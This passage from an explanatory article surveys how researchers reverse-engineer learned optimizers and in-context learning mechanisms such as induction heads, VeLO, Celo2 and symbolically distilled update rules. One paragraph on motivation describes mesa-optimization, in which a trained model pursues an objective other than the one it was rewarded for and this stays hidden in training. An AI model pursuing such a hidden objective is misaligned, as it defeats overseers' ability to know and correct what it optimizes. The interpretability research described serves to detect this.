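# Reverse-engineering learned optimizers and meta-learned learning rules

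## What is a learned learning algorithm, and what would count as understanding one?

A learned learning algorithm is a procedure for learning that was produced by training instead of written by a person. In most machine learning, a researcher chooses a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes), and a computer applies that rule many thousands of times. Some of the resulting networks can themselves learn. Sometimes researchers intended this and trained one network to adjust the weights of others. In other cases the ability developed because learning from recent input happened to help with the task. Either way, the new algorithm exists only in the network's weights. Reverse-engineering it means working out its steps from those weights and the network's internal activity.

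Researchers mostly describe what they find by comparison with algorithms they already know, so the hand-written ones come first.

### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

Training needs a loss f(θ), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on its data. The gradient gₜ = ∇f(θₜ) gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

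θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α gₜ

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. A loss is often steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so an α small enough not to overshoot in the steep directions gives very slow progress in the flat ones. The general remedy is preconditioning, which rescales the directions so that gradient descent needs fewer steps.

Momentum leaves the directions alone and adds a memory, the velocity v:

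vₜ₊₁ = β vₜ − α gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, gradients that keep pointing the same way build up to steps ten times as large as those of plain gradient descent, while gradients that flip sign from step to step mostly cancel.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

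mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

sₜ = β₂ sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝₜ = sₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√ŝₜ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps, and the third line corrects this. The usual settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √ŝₜ makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. On the first step, m̂ is g and ŝ is g², so each parameter moves by about α whether its gradient is large or tiny. Later, if noise keeps flipping the gradient's sign, m̂ shrinks while ŝ does not, and the steps automatically get shorter.

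An optimizer's state is the information it keeps between steps. Plain gradient descent has none, momentum has one number per parameter, and Adam has two. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) suggest a simple way to examine any optimizer, whether hand-designed or learned. They hold the state fixed, feed in a range of gradients, and plot the resulting parameter changes. For gradient descent the plot is a straight line whose slope gives the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down. RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that also tracks squared gradients, changes its slope. Gradient clipping, which caps very large updates, flattens it at both ends.

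### Two places for a learned algorithm to live

Meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. It has two nested loops. The inner loop runs the learning algorithm on one task. The outer loop trains that algorithm, scoring it by how well it learns in the inner loop.

The more literal way is to make the update rule itself a neural network. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the term −α gₜ with the output of an LSTM, a small recurrent network that has its own parameters φ and carries a memory from step to step. The LSTM receives the gradient for one parameter of the model being trained and returns a change to that parameter. It uses the same weights for every parameter but keeps a separate memory for each, so an LSTM with two layers of 20 units can train a model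 with tens of thousands of parameters.

The outer loop adjusts φ to lower the model's loss, summed over every step of a training run and averaged over many runs. The sum covers every step because the final loss alone would supply a training signal only at the last step. The outer loop uses Adam to make these adjustments, so the outermost learning rule is still hand-written.

The learned optimizer beat tuned versions of Adam, RMSProp and momentum on the problems it had trained for, which included random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and a small classifier of handwritten digits. It stayed ahead when the run lasted 200 steps instead of the 100 it had trained on, and when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, or two hidden layers instead of one. But when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the classifier's activation function, the simple nonlinearity inside each unit, from a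 sigmoid to a ReLU, the optimizer stopped working. Its earlier performance hadn't shown where this limit lay, though a readable version of the rule might have.

The other place for a learned algorithm is the activations of a network whose weights never change. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes anew for each input, and in a network that processes a long sequence, they can store what it has learned so far. Andrychowicz and colleagues trace the idea back to work on fixed-weight recurrent networks from 1990. Its best-known form today is in-context learning in language models. Given a prompt with a few English words and their French translations, followed by another English word, a model will often continue with the French translation, even though its weights have not changed. The outer loop here was ordinary training to predict the next token, with no explicit objective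 to produce a learning algorithm.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to measure in-context learning, which turned out not to be interchangeable. The first is few-shot accuracy, or performance on a task after several worked examples. The second, which the paper uses, is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

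An optimizer network is at least a separate network with a known function, whereas a language model's learning algorithm, if it has one, shares its weights with the model's other computations.

### Attention and the induction head

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

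Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector xᵢ at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, leaving out all positions later than i. The head then adds up the values according to those weights, and an output matrix O writes the sum back into the stream:

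change at position i = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where V is the matrix that makes the values. Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, while V and O determine what moves. Softmax makes the algebra awkward, and theorists often study linear self-attention, which leaves it out. In a full transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

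The induction head is the best-understood learning mechanism made of these parts. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Oakley" and some paragraphs later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has copied into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Oakley" now contains the information that "Mrs" preceded it. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, attends to "Oakley", and raises the probability of "Oakley" as the next token. In general, after A B … A the circuit predicts B. It needs two layers because the position of B initially contains no information about A. The circuit also works on random strings of tokens that never occurred in training, so it cannot be a table of memorised phrases.

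Olsson and colleagues proposed the much bolder hypothesis that induction heads and looser versions of them account for most in-context learning in large models. They acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for large models than for small attention-only ones, where knocking heads out gave strong causal evidence. The evidence from large models was correlational: induction heads appear early in training, at the same point where in-context learning suddenly improves.

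### Four grades of evidence

Safety researchers care about this because a trained model that itself optimizes for something may pursue an objective other than the one it was rewarded for in training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this phenomenon mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, though researchers dispute what should count as a case of it. Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards during training. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the agent may competently navigate to the wrong thing. Watching the agent in its training mazes would never reveal which objective it had learned, so the alternative is to examine its internals. Olsson and colleagues call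 in-context learning an obvious future route for this kind of hidden optimization.

Looking inside can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take from the neuroscientist David Marr a distinction between three levels of description: what a system computes and why, by what steps it does so, and in what physical form. For a neural network the lowest level holds no secrets, since every weight is there to read. A claim such as "this network runs gradient descent" belongs to the middle level. The evidence for such claims comes in four grades, here from weakest to strongest:

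1. The network's outputs match those of a known algorithm.
2. Probes can read the algorithm's intermediate quantities from the activations.
3. Causal interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.
4. A compact description can replace the network with little loss.

The easiest test, and a reasonable place to begin, is to give the network and the candidate algorithm the same examples and compare their outputs. But quite different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Gradient descent run to convergence, for example, finds the same best-fitting line through a set of points as solving the equations directly. Matching outputs on the tested inputs also doesn't guarantee a match on others. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules all give perfect accuracy on familiar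 data. On unfamiliar data, the models did not all follow the same rule. Output matching is much more informative when the candidate algorithms disagree on the test inputs.

An algorithm also has intermediate results. Gradient descent on a regression problem passes through a series of partly fitted solutions, so a network that runs it should have something like them in its activations, layer by layer. Researchers check for them with a linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict a quantity from the activations. They keep the probe simple because a more complex one may infer features that the network never uses, a concern described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

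Even a simple probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times chance. A partly fitted regression solution could likewise be present in the activations without the model using it.

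To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They can ablate a component, for example by replacing its activation with an average value, or patch in its activation from a different input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish necessity from sufficiency in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the component is removed, and sufficiency is the share that remains when everything else is removed.

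Even positive results support less than they seem to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to a model's activations that makes it refuse requests. The experiment shows that intervening at that spot changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the spot is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

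The induction-head hypothesis ran into this problem. Several studies had found that ablating induction heads damages few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran similar ablations on 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and also tracked function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact summary of the task in the prompt. The two types are mostly different heads, but a head that scores high as one tends to score fairly high as the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in the models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still did serious damage. Researchers had therefore attributed much of the damage in the earlier ablations to the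 wrong mechanism. The result also depended on the measure, because in the larger models induction heads had the greater effect on the 500th-versus-50th-token score.

Patching a single direction in activation space can fail more subtly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network in which one unit varies with the input but connects to nothing downstream, while a second connects to the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the direction that combines them carries the first unit's variation into the second, and the output changes as predicted, but by a route the network does not ordinarily use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from a real language model, where patching one such direction cut the correct answer's score advantage over its rival by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire layer containing that direction gave −8% on the same measure.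 Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful, but they are misleading on the narrower question of what the network does without intervention. Comparing the result with that of patching the whole layer is an easy safeguard.

The most demanding test of understanding is to write a short description of the algorithm, run it in place of the network, and measure how much worse it performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, but they note that a zip file also compresses and explains nothing. A person must also be able to follow the description. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem when they expanded a one-layer transformer into complete tables of which tokens promote which. The tables fully explained the algorithm, but they were far too big for anyone to keep in mind.

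Work on the induction head is an example of successfully reverse-engineering a learned learning algorithm. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that has to recall which label went with which item earlier in its input. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training can move the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model. In practice, only three of these mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third outputs that label. When they trained the model along only those three directions, it learned the task in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

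For larger networks the replacement is never so clean, and researchers report how much of the performance it keeps. Barez and colleagues give the usual formula for the case where a reconstruction stands in for a component's activations:

loss recovered = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

A value near 1 means that little is missing, but the score depends heavily on how badly the ablated network performs. If the original loss is 3 and ablation raises it to 10, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.7 scores 0.9, even though a rise from 3 to 3.7 may be a large drop in ability.

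A good score on familiar data can also fail to carry over to new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match nested brackets and then simplified the attention mechanism. Reducing its queries and keys to four dimensions left nearly every prediction unchanged on bracket patterns like those in training, but on new patterns the simplified network made errors while the original stayed almost perfect. A different simplification, which let the attention head attend to only one position at a time, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. This is also a mismatch, because a replacement has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes. It should be tested on inputs unlike those used to build it.

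## What has been found inside optimizers that are neural networks?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues devised the update-function plot described above to analyze four learned optimizers they had trained, each on a different kind of problem. Most of the mechanisms they found were familiar: momentum, gradient clipping, and learning rate schedules. But the networks implement some of these in ways nobody had designed, and a few details remain unexplained.

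### Four networks with only the gradient as input

Each optimizer is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that Andrychowicz and colleagues used. At step k it combines its state hₖ with the gradient gₖ of a single parameter x, and a list of readout weights w turns the new state into a change to that parameter:

hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + w · hₖ₊₁

Momentum fits the same template, with one number as the state and a linear F. In the learned optimizers, the state has many dimensions, and the outer loop trains both F and w. As with the earlier LSTM, one network serves every parameter and keeps a separate state for each. It gets no step counter, no loss value and no information about which layer the parameter is in, so any behavior that depends on these must come from the stream of gradients or the network's internal dynamics.

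The four tasks cover quite different loss surfaces:

- Linear regression, with f(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² and random A and b. The curvature is the same everywhere, and most optimization theory starts from surfaces like this.
- The Rosenbrock function, f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a standard test problem whose minimum lies in a curved valley with steep sides. Only the starting point varies.
- A classifier for "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and 8,577 parameters.
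- A convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It trains on random batches of 100 images, so its gradients are noisy, unlike those of the other three tasks.

The outer loop minimised the average loss over inner runs of a couple of hundred steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam separately on each task, trying 2,500 settings for each and choosing the best by the same average. The learned optimizer still had the lowest score on all four tasks, averaged over 64 test problems. The choice of score matters a little, because on linear regression the learned optimizer's better average came from faster early progress, while momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run.

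### How to read a recurrent optimizer

The update function is Δx = w · F(h, g), taken as a function of the gradient g with the state h held fixed. In the learned optimizers it was always close to a straight line around g = 0, so the negative of its slope there is an effective learning rate. If raising the gradient from 0 to 0.1 changes the update by −0.002, the effective learning rate at that state is 0.02.

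This describes the optimizer at one state. To study how the state changes, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a method Sussillo and Barak had developed for recurrent networks. It begins with a search for fixed points, which are states h\* that barely change while the input is held at g\*: h\* ≈ F(h\*, g\*). The search minimises ½‖F(h, g\*) − h‖² over h, at first with g\* = 0.

Near a fixed point, even a complicated F is roughly linear:

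F(h, g) ≈ h\* + J(h − h\*) + b g

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small change in each component of the state on each component of the next state. The vector b does the same for the gradient. J has certain special directions, its eigenvectors, along which one step of the dynamics simply multiplies a displacement by a number, the eigenvalue. In coordinates along these directions the equation separates into many independent ones. For direction j, leaving out a constant,

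vₖ₊₁ = βⱼ vₖ + αⱼ gₖ

Apart from the sign convention, this is the momentum rule, with the eigenvalue βⱼ as the momentum coefficient. If an eigenvalue is complex, its magnitude plays this role. Near a fixed point, a GRU with N units therefore amounts to N momentum optimizers running in parallel, each with its own timescale βⱼ and learning rate αⱼ.

Suppose one eigenvalue is 0.9, with α = 1, and the gradient stays at 1. Starting from zero, v goes to 1, then 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, then 2.71 and 3.44. It reaches 6.5 after ten steps and levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the gradient then drops to zero, v loses a tenth of its value at every step and takes about seven steps to halve. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, the limit would be 100 and halving would take 69 steps. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, v would never decay. The eigenvalue measures how long past gradients keep influencing the state, and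 α measures how strongly they enter it. Both numbers are needed because a direction with an eigenvalue near 1 still contributes almost nothing if its α is near zero.

### What the four optimizers do

On the first three tasks, the optimizer's state always converged to a single fixed point. Around it, one or two eigenvalues had large learning rates and the rest hardly mattered. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues moved the Rosenbrock optimizer's state along the dominant direction, the update function shifted up or down without changing shape, just as it does when the velocity changes in hand-written momentum. The MNIST optimizer spread the effect over several directions with different timescales, a combination researchers had already proposed as aggregated momentum.

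The clearest evidence comes from a network partway through outer training on linear regression, when it performed as well as tuned momentum but no better. One eigenvalue stood apart from the others, and its timescale and learning rate matched the best momentum settings for the task, which can be derived on paper. When the researchers ran the dynamics along the corresponding direction alone, they reproduced the whole network's behavior almost exactly. These simpler dynamics are a compact replacement for the network, which is the fourth grade of evidence. With more training the network began to outperform momentum, and the researchers had no such replacement for that better optimizer.

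Gradient clipping is visible in the update functions, which flatten out for large gradients. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve, but on Rosenbrock a noticeable share were large enough to reach the flat part. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that clipping lets the optimizer take large steps along the valley floor without taking dangerously large ones when it lands on the steep walls. The MNIST optimizer's update function bends back instead of leveling off, so beyond a certain size, a larger gradient produces a *smaller* update. Optimizers trained from other random seeds had the same bend, so it isn't an accident of one training run, but the researchers couldn't say what benefit it has.

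The learning rate schedules are more surprising, given that the network has no built-in step counter. Training had placed the initial state away from the fixed point. Even if every gradient is zero, the state drifts toward the fixed point over many steps, and its position on that path depends only on how many steps have passed. The drift is at right angles to the readout weights, so by itself it doesn't change the parameters, but it does change the slope of the update function. On linear regression and MNIST, the effective learning rate rose and then fell along this path, matching the warm-up and decay that practitioners often program by hand. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

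All four optimizers also lower their learning rate when gradients are large, as RMSProp and Adam do. To find out how, Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the fixed-point search with g\* held at a range of nonzero values. On the first three tasks, each value had its own fixed point, and these points formed an S-shaped curve, with large positive gradients at one end, large negative ones at the other, and the usual resting point in the middle. A run of large gradients moves the state toward one end of the curve, where the update function is shallower. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the effective learning rate rises again. Unlike RMSProp and Adam, the network does not divide by a running average.

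The lowest learning rate on the curve was close to the best fixed learning rate for momentum on the same task. The researchers attribute this to momentum needing a learning rate that is safe even for the rare large gradient, whereas the learned optimizer can take larger steps the rest of the time. This would explain part of the learned optimizer's lead over momentum, but hardly its lead over RMSProp and Adam, which also adapt their step sizes.

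The MNIST optimizer works differently again. It has a line of fixed points even when the gradient is zero, and the slope of the update function varies along that line. The eigenvalue in that direction is about 1, so a state that has moved along the line stays where it is, and different parameters can settle at different learning rates. Biases did have much lower effective learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher ones than earlier layers, although the optimizer receives no information about layers or parameter types. Gradient size is a plausible cue, since the biases in the later layers started out with much larger gradients than the weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this result is correlational, so the optimizer may be responding to some other property that varies with depth and parameter type.

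The evidence for the other mechanisms is stronger because it comes from the equations the network runs, not from a probe fitted to its activity. It is still incomplete, because finding a schedule and a form of clipping in the same network doesn't show how much each contributes to its advantage, or how they interact when the state is far from any fixed point. The researchers acknowledged that they had no overall picture of how the parts fit together, and suggested distilling the optimizer into a smaller one or a formula as a next step. They also hoped that knowing the mechanisms would let people predict where a learned optimizer will fail. That seems reasonable, since the clipping thresholds and timescales are tuned to the gradients of one task, but it remained a proposal.

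### VeLO: more compute and more built-in parts

Each of these networks was good at one kind of problem. Later attempts to build an optimizer that would work on almost anything used far more training and more complicated designs. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained one on about 6,000 tasks. They then ran it on the surface f(x, y) = ½(x − y)², where every point on the diagonal x = y is an equally good solution. Adam went to the nearest point on the diagonal. The learned optimizer also approached the diagonal but then drifted along it to the origin, as if the loss had included a penalty on large parameters. The experiment does not show what inside the network produces the drift.

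Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning) for the outer training of VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". That is roughly ten times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO has two levels. For each tensor (a weight matrix or bias vector) of the model being trained, an LSTM with 512 units takes in summary statistics and generates the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units. This network computes the update for each parameter in the tensor. The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange information.

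VeLO's hand-designed inputs provide much of what the earlier GRUs had to learn. They include running averages of the gradient with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, a running average of the squared gradient, and a version of the latter that saves memory by storing only row and column averages. The LSTM also receives the fraction of training completed and a set of signals that show whether the loss is falling, flat or rising. Finding momentum inside VeLO would therefore not be a discovery, because it is built into the inputs. The open question is how the trained parts use these inputs.

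Without tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It did worse on problems further from its training distribution. It fell behind tuned baselines on models above roughly 500 million parameters, was unstable on a language model with 8 billion, and became unreliable beyond 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. When used to train a new copy of its own architecture, VeLO made good progress at first and then diverged.

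Other researchers were less impressed with VeLO, even within its intended range. Metz and colleagues had reported that it matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) independently evaluated VeLO on that benchmark and found that it has a critical setting that needs tuning for each problem, doesn't reliably find better solutions than its competitors, and isn't faster. The only setting VeLO leaves to the user is the planned number of training steps. In *PyLO* (2026), Janson, Thérien and colleagues still describe VeLO as the best-performing publicly available learned optimizer, but say that people seldom use it, partly because of software obstacles. They also found that learned optimizers can improve substantially when the user adds an ordinary learning rate schedule and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters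 slightly at each step.

Metz and colleagues learned about VeLO's workings by observing its behavior from outside. When they varied the planned length of a run from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss always dropped sharply just before the end, so VeLO clearly uses its information about training progress. Its step sizes rose quickly at first and decayed later. They also differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors of the same model, a wider range than any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison produced. On small transformers, VeLO could effectively use batches about ten times larger than Adam could.

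These findings describe only outputs. Metz and colleagues call understanding what VeLO does "currently difficult" and list reverse-engineering it, as the GRU study did for its optimizers, among the open questions. A GRU optimizer applies one fixed function F to every parameter. In VeLO, a tiny network updates each parameter, and an LSTM keeps generating new weights for that network, so the update function differs from tensor to tensor and changes during training. Explaining the tiny network at one moment would therefore leave out the LSTM, which determines what the network computes. An LSTM of that size has roughly two million weights.

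### Celo2: less compute and a smaller learned part

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8×8-pixel images. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything the optimizer had been trained on. Training stayed stable and reached a lower loss than with tuned AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models.

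They attribute this success to Celo2 learning less than its predecessor, Celo. Celo, which took 24 GPU-hours to train, learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule, and it failed to carry over to large tasks. Celo2 leaves the learning rate and the schedule to the user and learns only the update rule, which is a single small network with two hidden layers of eight units. The network takes in the gradient, the parameter and running averages much like VeLO's, and returns one number for each parameter.

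Hand-written steps then process these numbers. For weight matrices, a procedure borrowed from the optimizer Muon orthogonalizes the update, which makes it about equally strong in every direction the matrix can change. Another step rescales the update to a standard size. Embeddings and one-dimensional parameters such as biases get ordinary Adam updates instead of updates from the learned network.

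| | GRU optimizers (2020) | VeLO (2022) | Celo2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | current gradient | gradient, parameter, running averages, loss trend, training progress | gradient, parameter, running averages |
| Memory between steps | learned | hand-written averages and a learned LSTM | hand-written averages |
| Learning rate and schedule | learned | learned, for a run length set by the user | set by the user |
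| Processing after the network | none | scaling by the size of the parameters | orthogonalization and rescaling |

Moudgil and colleagues tested which of these choices matter by changing them one at a time and training a language model with 30 million parameters. They used a simpler version of the optimizer, without orthogonalization or Adam, which reached a validation loss of 3.812. Without the rescaling step, the loss was 3.961. Randomly rescaling the practice tasks during outer training exposes the optimizer to a wider range of gradients, and without it the loss was 4.417. Using four hidden units instead of eight gave 4.128, and using sixteen gave 3.857. These ablations are useful for building optimizers, but they don't reveal what function the small network has learned.

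One of their comparisons comes closer to answering that question, though they ran it for a different purpose. Muon applies its orthogonalization to plain momentum. With one scaling factor set to match, Celo2 differs only in applying it to the learned network's output instead. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version of Celo2 finished with a validation loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but in this setting, replacing the learned rule with a line of hand-written algebra made almost no difference to the final loss.

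Similar final losses are only weak evidence that the network has simply learned momentum, partly because orthogonalization removes many of the differences between two updates before they reach the model. A direct test would feed both rules the same gradients and compare their outputs before orthogonalization. The simpler version, which drops orthogonalization and Adam but keeps the rescaling step, also trained the 124-million-parameter model stably, so the learned rule can work without them. Still, the similar losses are a reason not to credit the learned rule with everything Celo2 achieves.

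The methods that worked on the GRUs would need some adapting for Celo2. Its only memory is a set of running averages, so a fixed-point analysis would mostly recover their decay rates (0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999), which are already in its source code. The learned part is a fixed function with no memory, fewer than thirty inputs and a few hundred weights. This makes it far more manageable than VeLO's LSTM, and a natural place to try writing the rule out as a formula.

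## Can a learned update rule be rewritten as a short formula?

A learned update rule can sometimes be rewritten as a short formula, but the best results so far come from optimizers whose hand-designed inputs already contain much of the computation. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced symbolic distillation. This method uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces given input-output data.

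Searching directly for a formula that works well as an optimizer takes a lot of compute, because scoring each candidate means training a model with it. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network optimizer first and then fitting a formula to the finished network. To score a formula, they only have to compare its outputs with the network's.

### Fitting a formula to a trained optimizer

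Their first example is an LSTM optimizer of the kind Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, trained on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They run it and record the current gradient of a parameter, its previous 19 gradients, and the update that the LSTM returns. The symbolic regression works from 5,000 such samples. It keeps a population of 200 formulas built from arithmetic, powers, exponentials and functions such as tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out for large inputs. It repeatedly mutates these formulas, for example by changing a constant or inserting an operator, and keeps the ones that fit best. After about five hours on an ordinary processor, it returns a list of formulas ranging from simple to complicated. One of them is

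Δxₜ = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σᵢ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1]

where i runs from 0 to 19 and the cᵢ are fitted constants. Despite the unusual functions, its parts are familiar:

- The factor 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) is a decaying step size. For large t, asinh(t) grows like a logarithm, so each doubling of t cuts the step size by about 44%.
- The sum Σᵢ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ) resembles momentum. It is a weighted sum of the last 20 gradients, and tanh limits how much any one of them can contribute.
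- The function erfc(z) − 1 falls smoothly from +1 to −1 as z increases, which gives a form of clipping. However large the gradients are, the update never exceeds the current step size.

Fixed-point analysis found the same three mechanisms in the GRU optimizers. The formula takes the step count t as an explicit input, but the LSTM received only gradients. It presumably kept track of time in its hidden state, as the GRUs did. The formula has no hidden state, so it captures the schedule without showing how the network produces it.

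Zheng and colleagues tested the method on optimizers whose formulas they already knew. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the updates that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. They recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a coefficient of 0.6, the search gave the five most recent gradients weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, where the correct values are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, and R² was 0.97. For Adam, R² was 0.89. The recovered formula had the right overall structure, a weighted sum of gradients divided by the square root of a sum of squared gradients, but it also had some asinh terms that aren't in Adam.

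A formula can score well and still be wrong. In a test on a made-up rule containing the term e^(gₜ₋₄), the search returned 1 + gₜ₋₄ in its place, with an overall R² of 0.98. The two expressions nearly agree for a gradient of 0.1 (1.105 and 1.1) but differ widely for a gradient of 3 (20.1 and 4). Large gradients are rare, so such an error hardly affects R², but they are also where an optimizer is most likely to become unstable.

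The Adam result was also less robust than it looks. In an appendix test on two small problems, Zheng and colleagues report an R² of only 0.25 and 0.31 for a version of Adam, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 for the LSTM on raw gradients. Since Adam can be written in a few lines, a poor fit may only mean that the search failed, so the LSTM's scores don't show that it learned something too complicated for a formula.

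### Measuring how complicated a learned rule is

Zheng and colleagues use the distilled formulas to define two measures. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients a rule uses, weighted by their coefficients:

temporal perception field = Σᵢ i·|cᵢ| / Σᵢ |cᵢ|

For ordinary momentum, this is β/(1 − β), or 9 steps when β = 0.9. Mapping complexity is the complexity of the simplest formula that matches the optimizer to within a chosen error. It depends on the number and variety of operators in the formula and the number of input variables.

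They trained several LSTM optimizers on a small digit classifier, then tested both the optimizers and the formulas distilled from them on a deeper one. In the table, "Adam-style inputs" means gradients and momentum divided by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. "Better training" means a curriculum of longer and longer runs combined with imitation of hand-written optimizers.

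| LSTM optimizer | Mapping complexity | Loss with the network | Loss with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, better training | 220.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Adam-style inputs, better training | 121.4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Adam-style inputs | 104.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Adam-style inputs, smaller network | 80.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Adam-style inputs plus extra features, smaller network | 67.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

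Replacing the network with a formula raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.09 for the simplest optimizer, and from 0.19 ± 0.16 to 0.33 ± 0.19 for the most complicated one. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but every formula did worse than its network.

Mapping complexity depends partly on what the network receives as input. The optimizers with Adam-style inputs have simpler formulas partly because the division and the running averages, which are the hardest parts to recover, are computed before they reach the network. Adam itself has a complexity of 1 if its normalized momentum counts as an input. The temporal perception field also depends on the inputs. It was 25 steps or more for the LSTMs on raw gradients and about 2 to 6 for the others, whose inputs already contain information from earlier steps. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that, with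 the same inputs, a longer field goes with faster training, but they base this on small differences, such as 27.4 steps against 25.2.

Distillation still helped Zheng and colleagues improve their optimizer. The formulas showed that the rule learned from Adam-style inputs was fairly simple. They point out that this had not been apparent from the trained LSTM itself. They then cut the LSTM from two layers to one and narrowed its input layer, and the smaller network reached a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the original.

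### What an R² of 0.88 leaves unexplained

For the best of these optimizers, the distilled rule is

Δxₜ = −Σ_f Σ_τ W_{f,τ} · γ tanh(f_{t−τ}/γ)

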